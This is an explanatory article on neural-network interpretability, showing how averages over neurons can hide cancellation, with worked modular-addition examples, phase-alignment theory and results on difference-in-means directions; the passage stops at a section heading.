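# When averaging over neurons hides how a neural network computes

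## What it means to summarise a population of neurons

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and each consists of many small computing units called neurons. A network built for a laboratory experiment may have a few hundred neurons, while a large language model has hundreds of thousands or millions. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, but nobody can follow that many numbers one at a time. So they average or sum some quantity over the neurons and study the single number or direction that results, called a population summary.

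An obvious problem with averaging is that large contributions can cancel. The average of +100 and −100 is zero, the same as the average of 0 and 0. If a network computes by offsetting large contributions from some neurons with large contributions from others, a summary can be near zero, or the same for two networks that compute different things.

### From a neuron to an output

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total to get its activation. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron also has an outgoing weight for each output, and its contribution to that output is its activation times that weight. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of −1.5 contributes −3.

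In a network with one hidden layer, the output is simply the sum of these contributions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, write a network that takes in two numbers x and y as

f(x, y) = Σ_m ξ_m · σ(⟨h_x + h_y, θ_m⟩)

Here h_x and h_y are lists of numbers that encode the two inputs, and θ_m and ξ_m hold the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron m. The angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add the results", and σ is the nonlinear function. The sum runs over all hidden neurons.

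ReLU activations are never negative, but contributions can be, because outgoing weights can be. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* that, in image classifiers, the sign of a contribution shows whether it makes the target output more or less likely. Positive and negative contributions can therefore cancel in an average, which cannot happen with ReLU activations.

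Language models use much the same arithmetic. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes how each neuron adds its output vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running state (the residual stream). The model then scores each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, by taking the dot product of the final state with a vector for that token. *ACE* (2025) derives the neuron's direct contribution to the score, which is its activation times the dot product of its output vector with the token's vector, and shows that these contributions add up without interaction terms. This product leaves out the neuron's indirect effect through later layers, which take its output as part of their input.

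*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) includes effects that pass through several layers. The method moves the input in small steps from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input, and records how much of the change in the output passes through each neuron at each step. The contributions of all the neurons in a layer sum exactly to the total change in the output.

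### Modular addition and grokking

Some of the clearest evidence about cancellation comes from a toy problem, modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. For a clock with p hours, the network receives x and y and must output the remainder of x + y after division by p. He and colleagues use p = 23, so 20 + 7 gives 4. There are only 529 possible inputs and 23 possible outputs, so a researcher can inspect every weight and test every case.

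He and colleagues trained a network of 512 hidden ReLU neurons on this task and found that the weights of each neuron settled into cosine waves. Apart from its height, two numbers fix such a wave. Its frequency counts the complete cycles it makes as it goes once round the clock. Its phase is an angle that gives how far the wave has shifted sideways. For neuron m and clock position j, the weights were very nearly

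θ_m[j] = α_m cos(2πkj/p + φ_m) for the incoming weights, and

ξ_m[j] = β_m cos(2πkj/p + ψ_m) for the outgoing ones.

The frequency k is the same on the input and output sides of the neuron. The angles φ and ψ are its input and output phases, and α and β are the heights of the two waves. These five numbers replace 46 weights. With p = 23 there are 11 possible frequencies, and neurons with the same frequency form a frequency group.

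The same task is a standard setting for grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. To produce grokking, He and colleagues trained on three quarters of the 529 pairs and applied weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Training accuracy peaked by step 1,000, while the loss (a measure of error) on the held-out pairs stayed high. That loss then fell sharply until about step 10,000, after which test accuracy climbed slowly towards 100%. Because training accuracy is already near its maximum during the delay, it can't show when the network stops relying on memorised answers. Researchers who study grokking therefore look for a quantity inside the network that changes at that point, and an average over neurons is a natural candidate.

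### Averages over neurons

The simplest summary of N neurons with activations a_m is their mean activation, (1/N) Σ a_m. It measures how active the layer is on a given input and contains no information about outgoing weights.

Phases need a different kind of average because angles wrap around. The ordinary mean of 359° and 1° is 180°, which points in exactly the wrong direction. The usual remedy is to draw each angle as an arrow of length 1 and average the arrows. In the notation of complex numbers, exp(iφ) is the arrow with horizontal part cos φ and vertical part sin φ, so the average is

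Z = (1/N) Σ exp(iφ_m)

"Population phasor" is a descriptive name for Z, not a standard term. The length of Z is the resultant length, R, which physicists who study synchronised oscillators call the order parameter. The angle of Z is the circular mean direction. Two neurons with phases of 0° and 90° give R ≈ 0.71 and a mean direction of 45°. Two neurons at 0° and 180° give R = 0, as do three neurons with phases 120° apart, and in both cases the mean direction is undefined.

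R ranges from 0 to 1, but different arrangements of phases can give a low value. In *Phase-based spatial ordinal patterns for characterizing oscillatory dynamics*, Santos-Silva, Boaretto and colleagues (2026) state that R is 1 when all phases are equal, about 1/√N when they are random, and 0 when they are arranged symmetrically. A hundred random phases therefore give an R of about 0.1, only a little above the value for perfect symmetry. Many arrangements also give an R of exactly 0. For example, if the phases of 100 oscillators on a ring advance by a constant step, R is 0 whether they make one full turn around the ring or six, although the two waves look quite different.

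This happens in the modular-addition network. He and colleagues averaged the cosines and sines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ within a frequency group and found that all the averages were close to zero, although the network answered every question correctly. One could still compute a circular mean direction, because even a short mean vector has a direction, but the resulting angle would reflect little more than chance irregularities in how the phases were spread.

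The phasor also leaves out the heights of the waves. A neuron with tiny weights counts as much as one with large weights, because every arrow has length 1. This makes little difference in this network, whose neurons had waves of nearly equal height, but it could mislead in a network where a few neurons dominate.

### The other "mean direction"

In work on language models, "mean direction" usually refers to something else: the difference-in-means direction. A researcher collects inputs that show some property and inputs that lack it, records the activation vector h for each, and subtracts one average from the other:

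v = (mean of h over the positive inputs) − (mean of h over the negative inputs)

Marks and Tegmark used this recipe in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) to find a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The average here runs over inputs, and v keeps a separate coordinate for every coordinate of h. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computes such vectors for Llama 2-7B-Chat, and each has 4,096 entries. (They come from the residual stream, so the entries are coordinates of the running state and not neurons in the strict sense. The arithmetic is the same.)

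The vector v has a separate entry for each neuron, and the sum over neurons happens when v is used. To test whether a new input has the property, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) takes the dot product of the input's activations with v, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose average activations are (3, 1) on positive inputs and (1, 3) on negative ones, so v = (2, −2). An input that produces activations (5, 5) scores 10 − 10 = 0, the same as an input that leaves both neurons at zero.

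Averaging over inputs can also hide differences in how a neuron responds to the two classes. For example, a neuron's activation might be 4 on half of the positive inputs, 0 on the other half, and 2 on every negative input. Its mean activation is then 2 on both classes, so its entry in v is zero.

### Why researchers use summaries anyway

One reason is that the difference-in-means method takes little computation. It needs no training, only two averages and a subtraction, and *The Geometry of Truth* describes it as optimization-free. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, still list it as a commonly used method, and they build each of their vectors from 50 positive and 50 negative samples.

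Averages are also less noisy than the individual values they combine. Steering a language model means adding a vector to its activations to push its behaviour in one direction. An early method took that vector from a single pair of texts. Its successor averages over hundreds of pairs, and Braun credits this with a cleaner estimate of the direction. If the errors are independent, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so averaging a hundred samples cuts it to a tenth.

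Summaries also make it easier to compare networks. Hidden neurons have no natural order, because swapping two of them along with all their weights does not change the function the network computes. Neuron 17 in one network therefore has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another, whereas the mean activation and R do not depend on the numbering. (A difference-in-means vector does depend on it, but the scores it produces do not.) *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that higher-level descriptions can stay stable across models even when the components that implement them differ.

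Summaries often work. Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction, computed from statements about cities, to the hidden states of LLaMA-2-13B while it classified false statements about Spanish vocabulary. This raised the model's confidence that the statements were true 77% of the way to its level for true statements. A direction from logistic regression, which unlike the first requires training, raised it 13% of the way. Wu and colleagues found that difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting concepts and did better than sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break activations into many candidate features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that ranking for steering.

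### Net and gross contribution

If four neurons contribute +5, −4, +3 and −3 to an output, their net contribution is the sum, 1, and their gross contribution is the sum of the absolute values, 15. The cancellation factor is the gross divided by the absolute value of the net, so here it is also 15. The factor is 1 when all contributions have the same sign, and it grows without limit as the net approaches zero. When the net is zero, the factor is undefined and the gross has to be reported by itself. Liu and colleagues used the same three quantities and found substantial cancellation in networks that classify handwritten digits.

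Four neurons that contribute +0.25 each also have a net contribution of 1, but their cancellation factor is 1. The two groups have the same effect on the output, but removing a neuron can distinguish them. Without its first neuron, the second group still contributes 0.75, whereas the original group's contribution drops from 1 to −4.

Numerical analysts call this ratio the "condition number" and have long used it to measure how hard a sum is to compute accurately, as in *Parallel Algorithms for Summing Floating-Point Numbers* (2016). If every term is off by at most some small fraction, the sum can be off by as much as that fraction times the condition number (*QRecoupling.jl*, 2026). In the four-neuron example, an account accurate to within 1% for each neuron's contribution could still be wrong about the output by 15%.

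The gross figure also depends on how finely we divide the network. If we merge the first neuron with the second and the third with the fourth, the contributions become +1 and 0. The net is still 1, but the gross falls from 15 to 1. So a cancellation factor means little unless we know the level at which it was measured.

### Three ways to get almost nothing

A net contribution near zero can come about in three ways. The neurons may be inactive. They may be active but have only weak effects on the output. Or their effects may be strong and cancel. Four imaginary neurons illustrate each case:

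| Cause | Activations | Outgoing weights | Mean activation | Net | Gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive neurons | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, −5, 3, −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak effects | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Strong effects that cancel | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, −5, 3, −3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |

The net contribution is nearly the same in every row. Mean activation distinguishes the first row and gross contribution distinguishes the last, so a researcher needs both measures. A small net contribution can also have different causes within a single neuron's onward connections. Liu and colleagues call a neuron "silent" when it is active but contributes little to the output. They found some silent neurons whose pathways to the output are individually weak, and others whose pathways are strong but oppose each other.

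A phasor near zero calls for even more caution. It shows only that the phases are spread out, not how strongly any neuron affects the output, because every arrow has length 1 regardless of the neuron's activation or weights.

### Reproducing an output and explaining it

How much this matters depends on what the summary is for. A table with 529 entries reproduces every answer of the modular-addition network but doesn't show how the network computes them. Likewise, replacing the group of neurons that contribute +5, −4, +3 and −3 with a single neuron that contributes +1 would leave the output unchanged on that input. This may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict or steer the output, but it fails as an explanation because it leads to wrong predictions about what happens when one of the four neurons changes.

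Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role. A component is causally relevant if removing it changes the behaviour. But several accounts of what the component does can fit the same change, and choosing between them takes experiments for which they predict different results. In a network with one hidden layer, the net contribution of all the neurons is the output, so it reproduces the output perfectly whatever the individual neurons are doing.

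## Theory: which computations a sum over neurons can hide

In the modular-addition network, basic trigonometry shows that one neuron's contribution to each output has three terms. One peaks at the right answer, and the network works well only if the other two at least approximately cancel in the sum over neurons.

### The contribution of one neuron

ReLU makes the algebra awkward, so Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, worked mainly with a squared activation, σ(u) = u². He et al. made the same substitution and had some evidence to support it. When they replaced ReLU with u² in a trained network, without retraining, the network still answered every question correctly.

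Take a neuron whose waves both have height 1, and write ω for 2πk/p. Given the inputs x and y, the neuron adds two values of its incoming wave:

cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) = 2cos(ω(x−y)/2) · cos(ω(x+y)/2 + φ)

Squaring this, and using cos²A = ½(1 + cos 2A), gives the activation:

2cos²(ω(x−y)/2) · {1 + cos(ω(x+y) + 2φ)}

The contribution to output j is the activation times the outgoing weight, cos(ωj + ψ). A product of two cosines splits into a cosine of the difference and a cosine of the sum, so the contribution is

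2cos²(ω(x−y)/2) · {cos(ωj + ψ) + ½cos(ω(x+y−j) + 2φ−ψ) + ½cos(ω(x+y+j) + 2φ+ψ)}

The middle term is the useful one. When ψ = 2φ, its phases cancel, leaving ½cos(ω(x+y−j)), which is largest when j is the correct sum, whatever the neuron's φ. The relation ψ = 2φ between a neuron's two phases is called phase alignment.

The other two terms interfere with the addition. The bias term, cos(ωj + ψ), favours the same outputs whatever the sum is. The mirror term, ½cos(ω(x+y+j) + 2φ+ψ), peaks at minus the sum plus a shift that depends on the neuron's phases. (These names are not standard.) The bias term has twice the amplitude of the wanted term, so a single neuron adds poorly.

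Now add up N neurons of the same frequency. The sum of cos(A + δ_m) over the neurons is N times the horizontal part of exp(iA) · mean exp(iδ_m), so each term survives only to the extent that its phases agree. Three averages therefore settle everything the group computes:

- the mean of exp(iψ), for the bias term
- the mean of exp(i(2φ−ψ)), for the wanted term
- the mean of exp(i(2φ+ψ)), for the mirror term

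The network needs the middle average to be large and the other two to be close to zero. Through distributed cancellation, the unwanted parts of many contributions sum to zero and the wanted part remains. The population phasor of the input phases, the mean of exp(iφ), is not one of these three averages.

### Two networks with the same phases

A clock with seven hours and just three neurons, all of frequency 1, can show what a phasor misses. The neurons' input phases are 0°, 120° and 240° (0, 2π/3 and 4π/3 in radians). In network A, every neuron has ψ = 2φ. Network B is a copy of A with the output phases of neurons 2 and 3 swapped, so every neuron has ψ = φ. The table shows how much each neuron in both networks contributes to output 5, the correct answer to 2 + 3.

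| Neuron | φ | ψ in A | ψ in B | Activation (A and B) | Contribution in A | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 1.262 | −0.281 | −0.281 |
| 2 | 120° | 240° | 120° | 0.433 | −0.318 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 240° | 120° | 240° | 3.175 | 3.034 | −2.327 |
| Sum | | | | 4.870 | 2.435 | −2.194 |

Network A gives its highest score, 2.435, to output 5. Network B gives the same score to output 2, which is −5 modulo 7. The averages for the bias, wanted and mirror terms are 0, 1 and 0 in A, and 0, 0 and 1 in B. So for all 49 pairs of inputs, A computes x + y and B computes −(x + y).

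Both networks have an input phasor of zero and an output phasor of zero. The list of input phases contains the same three angles in A and B, and so does the list of output phases, so any histogram, measure of spread or higher harmonic that treats the two lists separately is also the same. Recorded activations cannot distinguish the networks either, because the incoming weights are identical. Every neuron therefore has the same activation in both networks on every input, and any mean activation or difference-in-means direction is the same too.

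The mean of exp(i(2φ−ψ)) does separate A from B, because it equals 1 for A and 0 for B. It is a relation-first average because the researcher computes 2φ−ψ inside each neuron before averaging over neurons.

Such an average detects only the relation it was built for. Network B is as orderly as A, since ψ = φ holds exactly in every neuron. But its mean of exp(i(2φ−ψ)) is zero, as it would tend to be for randomly paired phases. A researcher who does not know the relation in advance could compute the mean of exp(i(aφ + bψ)) for several small integers a and b and look for values near 1.

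A phasor can also be zero when there is little cancellation between neurons. The gross contribution to output 5 in A is 3.633, so the cancellation factor is only about 1.5. The bias and mirror terms cancel completely, but they are parts of each neuron's contribution, and one neuron still supplies most of the score.

The phasor can also differ between networks that do the same thing. Adding 180° to the input phase of neuron 2 in A flips the sign of its incoming wave, but squaring removes that change, so every activation and every output is unchanged. The input phases are now 0°, 300° and 240°, though, and the resultant length rises from 0 to 0.67.

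### Why the pairing matters

The example illustrates a general point in the theory of wide networks. *Mean-field Analysis of Generalization Errors* (2023) points out that the joint distribution of incoming and outgoing weights is what matters, because the numbering of hidden neurons doesn't affect the output. *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks* (2023) likewise describes a two-layer network by the distribution of pairs (a, w), with one pair of outgoing and incoming weights for each neuron. Going from A to B swaps only the outgoing weights of two neurons, which changes the joint distribution but not the separate distributions of a and w.

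For squared activations we can say exactly which facts about the joint distribution count. Tian (2024), in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, studied networks with separate incoming waves for x and y and represented each wave by a complex number that holds its height and phase. Tian proved that the squared-error loss depends on the weights only through sums of the form

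r = Σ_m z_m · z′_m · z″_m

in which the three numbers multiplied together always belong to the same neuron: two from its incoming waves and one from its outgoing wave. For the wanted term, the angle of this product is φ_x + φ_y − ψ, or 2φ − ψ when the two incoming waves share a phase. The sum is therefore a relation-first average again, except that neurons with taller waves count for more.

In the best networks of this kind, the phases must also align within each neuron. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Depen Morwani and colleagues about squared-activation networks with at least 4(p−1) neurons. A network's margin is roughly the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer, for weights of a given size. If such a network maximises its margin, then φ_x + φ_y = ψ in every neuron and at least one neuron uses each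 frequency, though neither condition concerns the average phase.

He and colleagues analysed theoretically how the phases change during training, assuming infinitely many neurons and a simplified version of the training dynamics that holds when the starting weights are very small. At the start, φ and ψ are independent and spread uniformly round the circle. At the end, φ is still uniform and ψ equals 2φ, which makes ψ uniform as well. Both phasors are therefore zero before and after training, while the mean of exp(i(2φ−ψ)) rises from 0 to 1. In this idealised setting, comparing the phasors before and after training would not reveal any effect of training.

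### Which phases have to cancel

Under phase alignment, the bias term has phase 2φ and the mirror term has phase 4φ. With squared activations, the means of exp(i2φ) and exp(i4φ) over a frequency group must therefore both be zero for these terms to cancel. He and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of a fully diversified network.

For evenly spaced phases there is a simple rule: N of them cancel at nφ unless n is a multiple of N. Three phases meet both conditions. Doubling 0°, 120° and 240° gives the same three angles in another order, and so does multiplying them by four. Four phases, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, cancel at 2φ, but multiplying them by four turns every one into 0°, so the mirror term survives at full strength. The output is then proportional to

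cos(ω(x+y−j)) + cos(ω(x+y+j)) = 2cos(ω(x+y)) · cos(ωj)

which gives j and −j the same score. On the seven-hour clock this four-neuron network answers 2 + 3 with a tie between 3 and 4. Its input and output phasors are both zero, exactly as in the three-neuron network that adds correctly.

He and colleagues also ran a test that bears on the choice of harmonic, using networks of 128 neurons with phases spread over only part of the circle. The table lists the networks' losses next to the average lengths calculated directly for phases that fill an arc evenly.

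| Arc covered by φ | Length of mean exp(iφ) | Length of mean exp(i2φ) | Loss (He and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72° | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.82 |
| 144° | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.002 |
| 216° | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 288° | 0.23 | 0.19 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 360° | 0 | 0 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Widening the arc always shortens the ordinary phasor, but both the loss and the average at 2φ get worse from 216° to 288°. Five settings are limited evidence, and the 4φ average also has an effect, but the ordering fits the theory. Even the network with a resultant length of 0.50 had a tiny loss.

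ReLU adds to the conditions. It equals ½(u + |u|), and the linear half, multiplied by the outgoing wave, is proportional to

cos(ω(x−y)/2) · {cos(ω(x+y)/2 − ωj + φ−ψ) + cos(ω(x+y)/2 + ωj + φ+ψ)}

With ψ = 2φ, these two waves have phases −φ and 3φ. Neither wave helps with addition, so φ and 3φ must cancel too. This is the first point where the ordinary phasor matters. He and colleagues note that phase symmetry removes the linear half and leaves the network with |u|.

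Network A fails this longer test because multiplying its phases by three turns them all into 0°. If A uses ReLU activations to compute 1 + 1, neuron 2 receives a total input of −1.98. Squaring turned this input into the largest of the three activations, but ReLU sets it to zero, and the network outputs 6. Five evenly spaced phases cancel at φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ, and a five-neuron ReLU network built from them correctly outputs 2.

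The |u| half also produces waves at 6φ, 8φ and higher even multiples, with heights that shrink quickly. With five evenly spaced phases, the first of these that does not cancel in the sum is at 10φ, and it is 1/21 as high as the wanted term. As the phases cover the circle more densely, the sum approaches an integral over φ, in which all these waves cancel.

### A leftover that depends on the inputs

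One unwanted effect remains even when every phase condition holds. The factor 2cos²(ω(x−y)/2), which multiplies the whole contribution, equals 1 + cos(ω(x−y)). Multiplying the wanted term, ½cos(ω(x+y−j)), by it creates two further waves, ¼cos(ω(2x−j)) and ¼cos(ω(2y−j)), which peak at twice x and twice y. He and colleagues proved that with squared activations, equal numbers of neurons at every frequency and perfect cancellation, the score of output j is proportional to

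−1 + (p/2)·[j = x+y] + (p/4)·[j = 2x] + (p/4)·[j = 2y]

where a square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true on the clock and 0 otherwise. For 2 + 3 with p = 7, output 5 gets 2.5, outputs 4 and 6 get 0.75, and the rest get −1. The right answer wins, but with two false peaks behind it.

Spreading φ cannot remove these peaks, because x and y share one phase in this network. Gromov's version gives each neuron separate phases φ_x and φ_y, with ψ = φ_x + φ_y. The wave that peaks at 2x then has phase 2φ_x − ψ = φ_x − φ_y. These waves cancel in the sum if this difference varies from neuron to neuron, but they add up and leave the false peak if it is always zero.

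Tian's results show that a network with separate waves for x and y can remove the peaks exactly with six neurons per frequency. One way is to take three neurons with the phases of network A and add a copy of each in which both the y wave and the outgoing wave are upside down. The wanted product contains both reversed waves, so its sign does not change. The waves at 2x and 2y each change sign once, so they cancel against the originals. Tian trained a network with 20 hidden neurons on the seven-hour clock and found six neurons at each of the three frequencies. When Tian deleted the part of the loss that penalises waves in 2x and 2y, training produced three neurons per frequency, in the pattern of network A.

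### Exact and random cancellation

The phases in these small networks cancel because someone, or the training process, arranged them that way. Random phases also cancel, but only approximately. If N phases are independent and uniform on the circle, the average of R² is exactly 1/N, so R is typically about 1/√N.

A measured value means little without this baseline. The 512 neurons of He and colleagues share 11 frequencies, which makes about 47 neurons per group and a baseline of 0.15. About one random group in twenty would have an R above 0.25. An R of 0.1 is therefore no evidence of a symmetrical arrangement, because random phases would give a similar value, but an R of 0.01 would be evidence, because fewer than one random group in 200 gets that low. The same baseline applies to the averages at 2φ and 4φ, and to relation-first averages. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the mean of exp(i(2φ−ψ)) will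 have a length of about 0.15 in a group of this size.

Approximate cancellation can be enough for correct answers. The wanted terms all point the same way and add up to something proportional to N, while the unwanted ones wander and add up to something proportional to √N. Gromov built a network on this principle, with random input phases and output phases that satisfy the alignment relation. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, measured how wide such a network must be on a clock with 97 hours, averaging over 40 random draws of the phases:

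| Hidden neurons | Accuracy, squared activation | Accuracy, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19.5% | 4.2% |
| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 74.8% |
| 256 | 100% | 97.9% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% |

ReLU needs several times as many neurons, as expected, because it has more terms to cancel. The squared network with 64 neurons is more surprising, because its unwanted waves have to offset one another across frequencies. Its neurons cover 49 frequencies (counting zero), so most frequencies have only one neuron and no cancellation can happen within them. A phasor computed for one frequency at a time would not show the cancellation across frequencies, since a single neuron's arrow always has length 1.

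Swaroop also calculated that one ReLU neuron adds 0.135 on average to the score of the correct answer, with a standard deviation of 0.48. A typical neuron therefore provides little information about the answer, even though the network of 512 neurons is almost always right. Both Swaroop and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proved that the accuracy of random-phase ReLU networks tends to 100% as the width grows. The second proof uses the fact that each neuron's contribution lies between −2 and 2 and is independent of the others, so the average over neurons converges to its expected value.

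The right answer only has to score highest, so the scores can contain some error. On a 97-hour clock, Tian's exact construction uses six neurons per frequency, or 288 in total. In Swaroop's test, 192 squared-activation neurons with random phases reached an accuracy that rounded to 100.00%. Gromov found that training adjusts the phases so that they cancel more fully than random ones do.

Random cancellation requires a wide network when a task creates many unwanted terms. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends Gromov's construction from two numbers to S numbers by raising each neuron's total input to the power S. The number of cross-terms in the expansion grows exponentially with S, and so does the width needed to suppress them.

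### Equal class means

The difference-in-means direction averages over inputs rather than neurons, but it loses information in a similar way. *LEACE* (2023), a paper by Nora Belrose and colleagues about erasing a concept from a network's activations, settled what this direction can and cannot detect. If the mean of the activation vector h is the same for every class of inputs, no linear predictor b + Wh achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.

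The proof assumes a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that most classifiers use, so the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. Replacing every prediction within a class with the average prediction for that class therefore cannot raise the expected loss. Since the predictor is linear, this average is its prediction at the class mean. If the class means are equal, the average prediction is the same for every class, so some constant does at least as well as the linear predictor. The paper also proves the converse, that if no linear predictor beats a constant on cross-entropy, the class means must be equal.

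For two classes, then, v is zero exactly when no information about the class is linearly available. *The Geometry of Truth* uses the theorem to connect difference-in-means directions with erasure. Projecting out a single direction removes all linearly available information about a two-way distinction only if that direction is v.

But nonlinear information can remain. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often, on inputs of one class, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1), equally often, on inputs of the other. Both class means are (0, 0), so v = 0. The product of the two activations still identifies the class, because it is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second. ReLU neurons cannot have negative activations, but adding 1 to every activation gives an example that works for them, with (2, 2) or (0, 0) for the first class and (2, 0) or (0, 2) for the second. Here |h₁ − h₂|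 is 0 for the first class and 2 for the second, and two ReLU neurons in the next layer are enough to compute it.

"No better than a constant" refers to the loss. Accuracy can still be above chance when v is zero. In the ReLU example, a rule that picks the first class whenever h₁ + h₂ exceeds 3 gets three of the four cases right. This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

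The cause is the same as in the phase example. The class means describe each neuron separately, so they don't show which activations occur together on one input, just as separate phase lists don't show which phases belong to one neuron. In both cases, combining the values before averaging fixes the problem.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extended the theorem from linear predictors to polynomials. If the classes agree on the averages of all products of up to n activations, no polynomial of degree n predicts the class better than a constant. A polynomial of higher degree still might. For example, if three neurons have activations of 1 or −1 and the class is the sign of their product, the classes agree on each neuron's mean and on the average product of each pair, and only the product of all three distinguishes them.

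Networks can use such information. Quirke and Belrose edited a set of training images so that every class had the same mean and the same covariances, then trained image classifiers on them. Two modern architectures, Swin and ConvNeXt, learned slowly for about 16 passes through the data, after which their loss dropped sharply and ended below what they reached on the original images. The editing treated each class differently, and Quirke and Belrose attribute the drop to class information that this added to the higher-order statistics. The drop therefore doesn't show that the networks recovered information from the original images, but it does show that they can learn to classify images when every class has the same mean and covariances.

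### When a summary is enough

A summary is adequate when the quantity of interest depends on the neurons only through that summary. This can happen when the neurons agree. If all the neurons in a frequency group have the same φ and the same ψ, the group behaves like one neuron with a taller outgoing wave, and the two phasors describe it fully. If they share only φ, the separate lists of input and output phases still contain everything, because there is only one way to pair them. A sum of contributions is adequate when they all have the same sign. The net then equals the gross, and removing a neuron reduces the total by that neuron's share without reversing the total's sign.

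Disagreement among neurons does no harm if the summary weights them as the readout does, where the readout is whatever later part of the network uses their activations. A sum weighted by the outgoing weights gives the group's contribution exactly, but mean activation tracks an output only if those weights are all about equal. Similarly, if an output is a linear function w·h + b, its average differs between two classes by exactly w·v, where v is the difference between the class means of h. Equal class means then guarantee equal average outputs, whatever the individual neurons do. Later layers of a language model are not linear, and experiments, including those on steering, have to determine how close to linear their behavior is.

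The sum is also enough if only the output matters. Splitting every neuron of network A into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, produces a six-neuron network with the same scores on every question and the same averages over 2φ−ψ and the other phase combinations. The two networks' outputs differ only when a single neuron is changed. Removing neuron 3 from A lowers the score of output 5 on the question 2 + 3 from 2.435 to −0.599, while removing one of its two copies from the larger network lowers it to 0.918.

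## Experiments on networks trained to do modular addition

The weights of the small example networks came from a formula. A trained network might add in some other way, so researchers had to measure the phases in trained networks. Three such studies found the same phase relation inside each neuron, although their clocks, training methods and wave shapes differed.

### Phases in a trained network

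He and colleagues trained their main network on all 529 pairs without weight decay, which gives cleaner weights than the grokking set-up. They then split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies. Each of the 512 neurons had nearly all its weight at one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. They also plotted ψ against 2φ, with one point per neuron, and the points fell on the line ψ = 2φ.

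For one frequency group, He and colleagues plotted the phases φ and their multiples 2φ, 3φ and 4φ. Each set of angles was spread almost evenly around the circle, so the averages of their cosines and sines were close to zero. These averages have to be small for all four multiples for the unwanted terms in a ReLU network to cancel. The training objective has no term for phases, so the network arrived at this arrangement just by reducing its error.

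### From broad waves to a single answer

The score formula described earlier, with its false peaks at 2x and 2y, is Proposition 4.2 in the paper. It assumes that every frequency has N neurons, that the phases cancel at 2φ and 4φ, and that the product of the wave heights, a = α²β, is the same in every neuron.

The condition on the phases contains a misprint. The paper's Definition 4.1(iii) puts the sum inside the exponential, exp(iι·Σφ_m) = 0, and no phases can satisfy that, because the exponential of an imaginary number always has length 1. The intended condition is Σ exp(iι·φ_m) = 0 for ι = 2 and ι = 4, which is how He and colleagues write it in their online explainer. (The definition also has αβ² where the squared input wave calls for α²β.)

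Once the phases have cancelled, one frequency group gives output j the score

(aN/2)·cos(ω(x+y−j)) + (aN/4)·{cos(ω(2x−j)) + cos(ω(2y−j))}

A single wave like this has a broad peak. At the lowest frequency on a 23-hour clock, the first term gives the neighbours of the right answer 96% of the right answer's score. The peak becomes sharp when the network adds up the frequencies, because for any whole number z

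Σ cos(2πkz/p), for k from 1 to (p−1)/2, equals (p−1)/2 if z is a multiple of p and −½ otherwise.

Each of the three waves turns into a single spike and is flat everywhere else. The two false peaks are half as high as the correct one.

For 20 + 7 on the 23-hour clock, the right answer, 4, scores 5.25aN. Outputs 17 and 14, which are twice 20 and twice 7 on that clock, score 2.375aN each, and every other output scores −0.5aN. The right answer leads the two false peaks by 2.875aN, or aNp/8 in general. If x = y, all three peaks fall on the right answer, and its lead over every other output is four times as large.

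The false peaks have little effect on the output because the network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which magnifies differences exponentially. The total probability of all wrong answers is at most p·exp(−aNp/8). With 47 neurons per frequency, a wave height of only 0.43 is enough to keep this total below 0.1%.

He and colleagues also built networks of 128 neurons whose phases covered the full circle, and varied only the number of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. Giving all 23 outputs the same score would give a loss of 3.14. In an ideal version of these networks, the phase averages within a group are zero and the mean of exp(i(2φ−ψ)) is 1, however many frequencies there are. So even the right relation-first average can't be used to predict how sharp the final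 answer will be.

### Swapping the activation function

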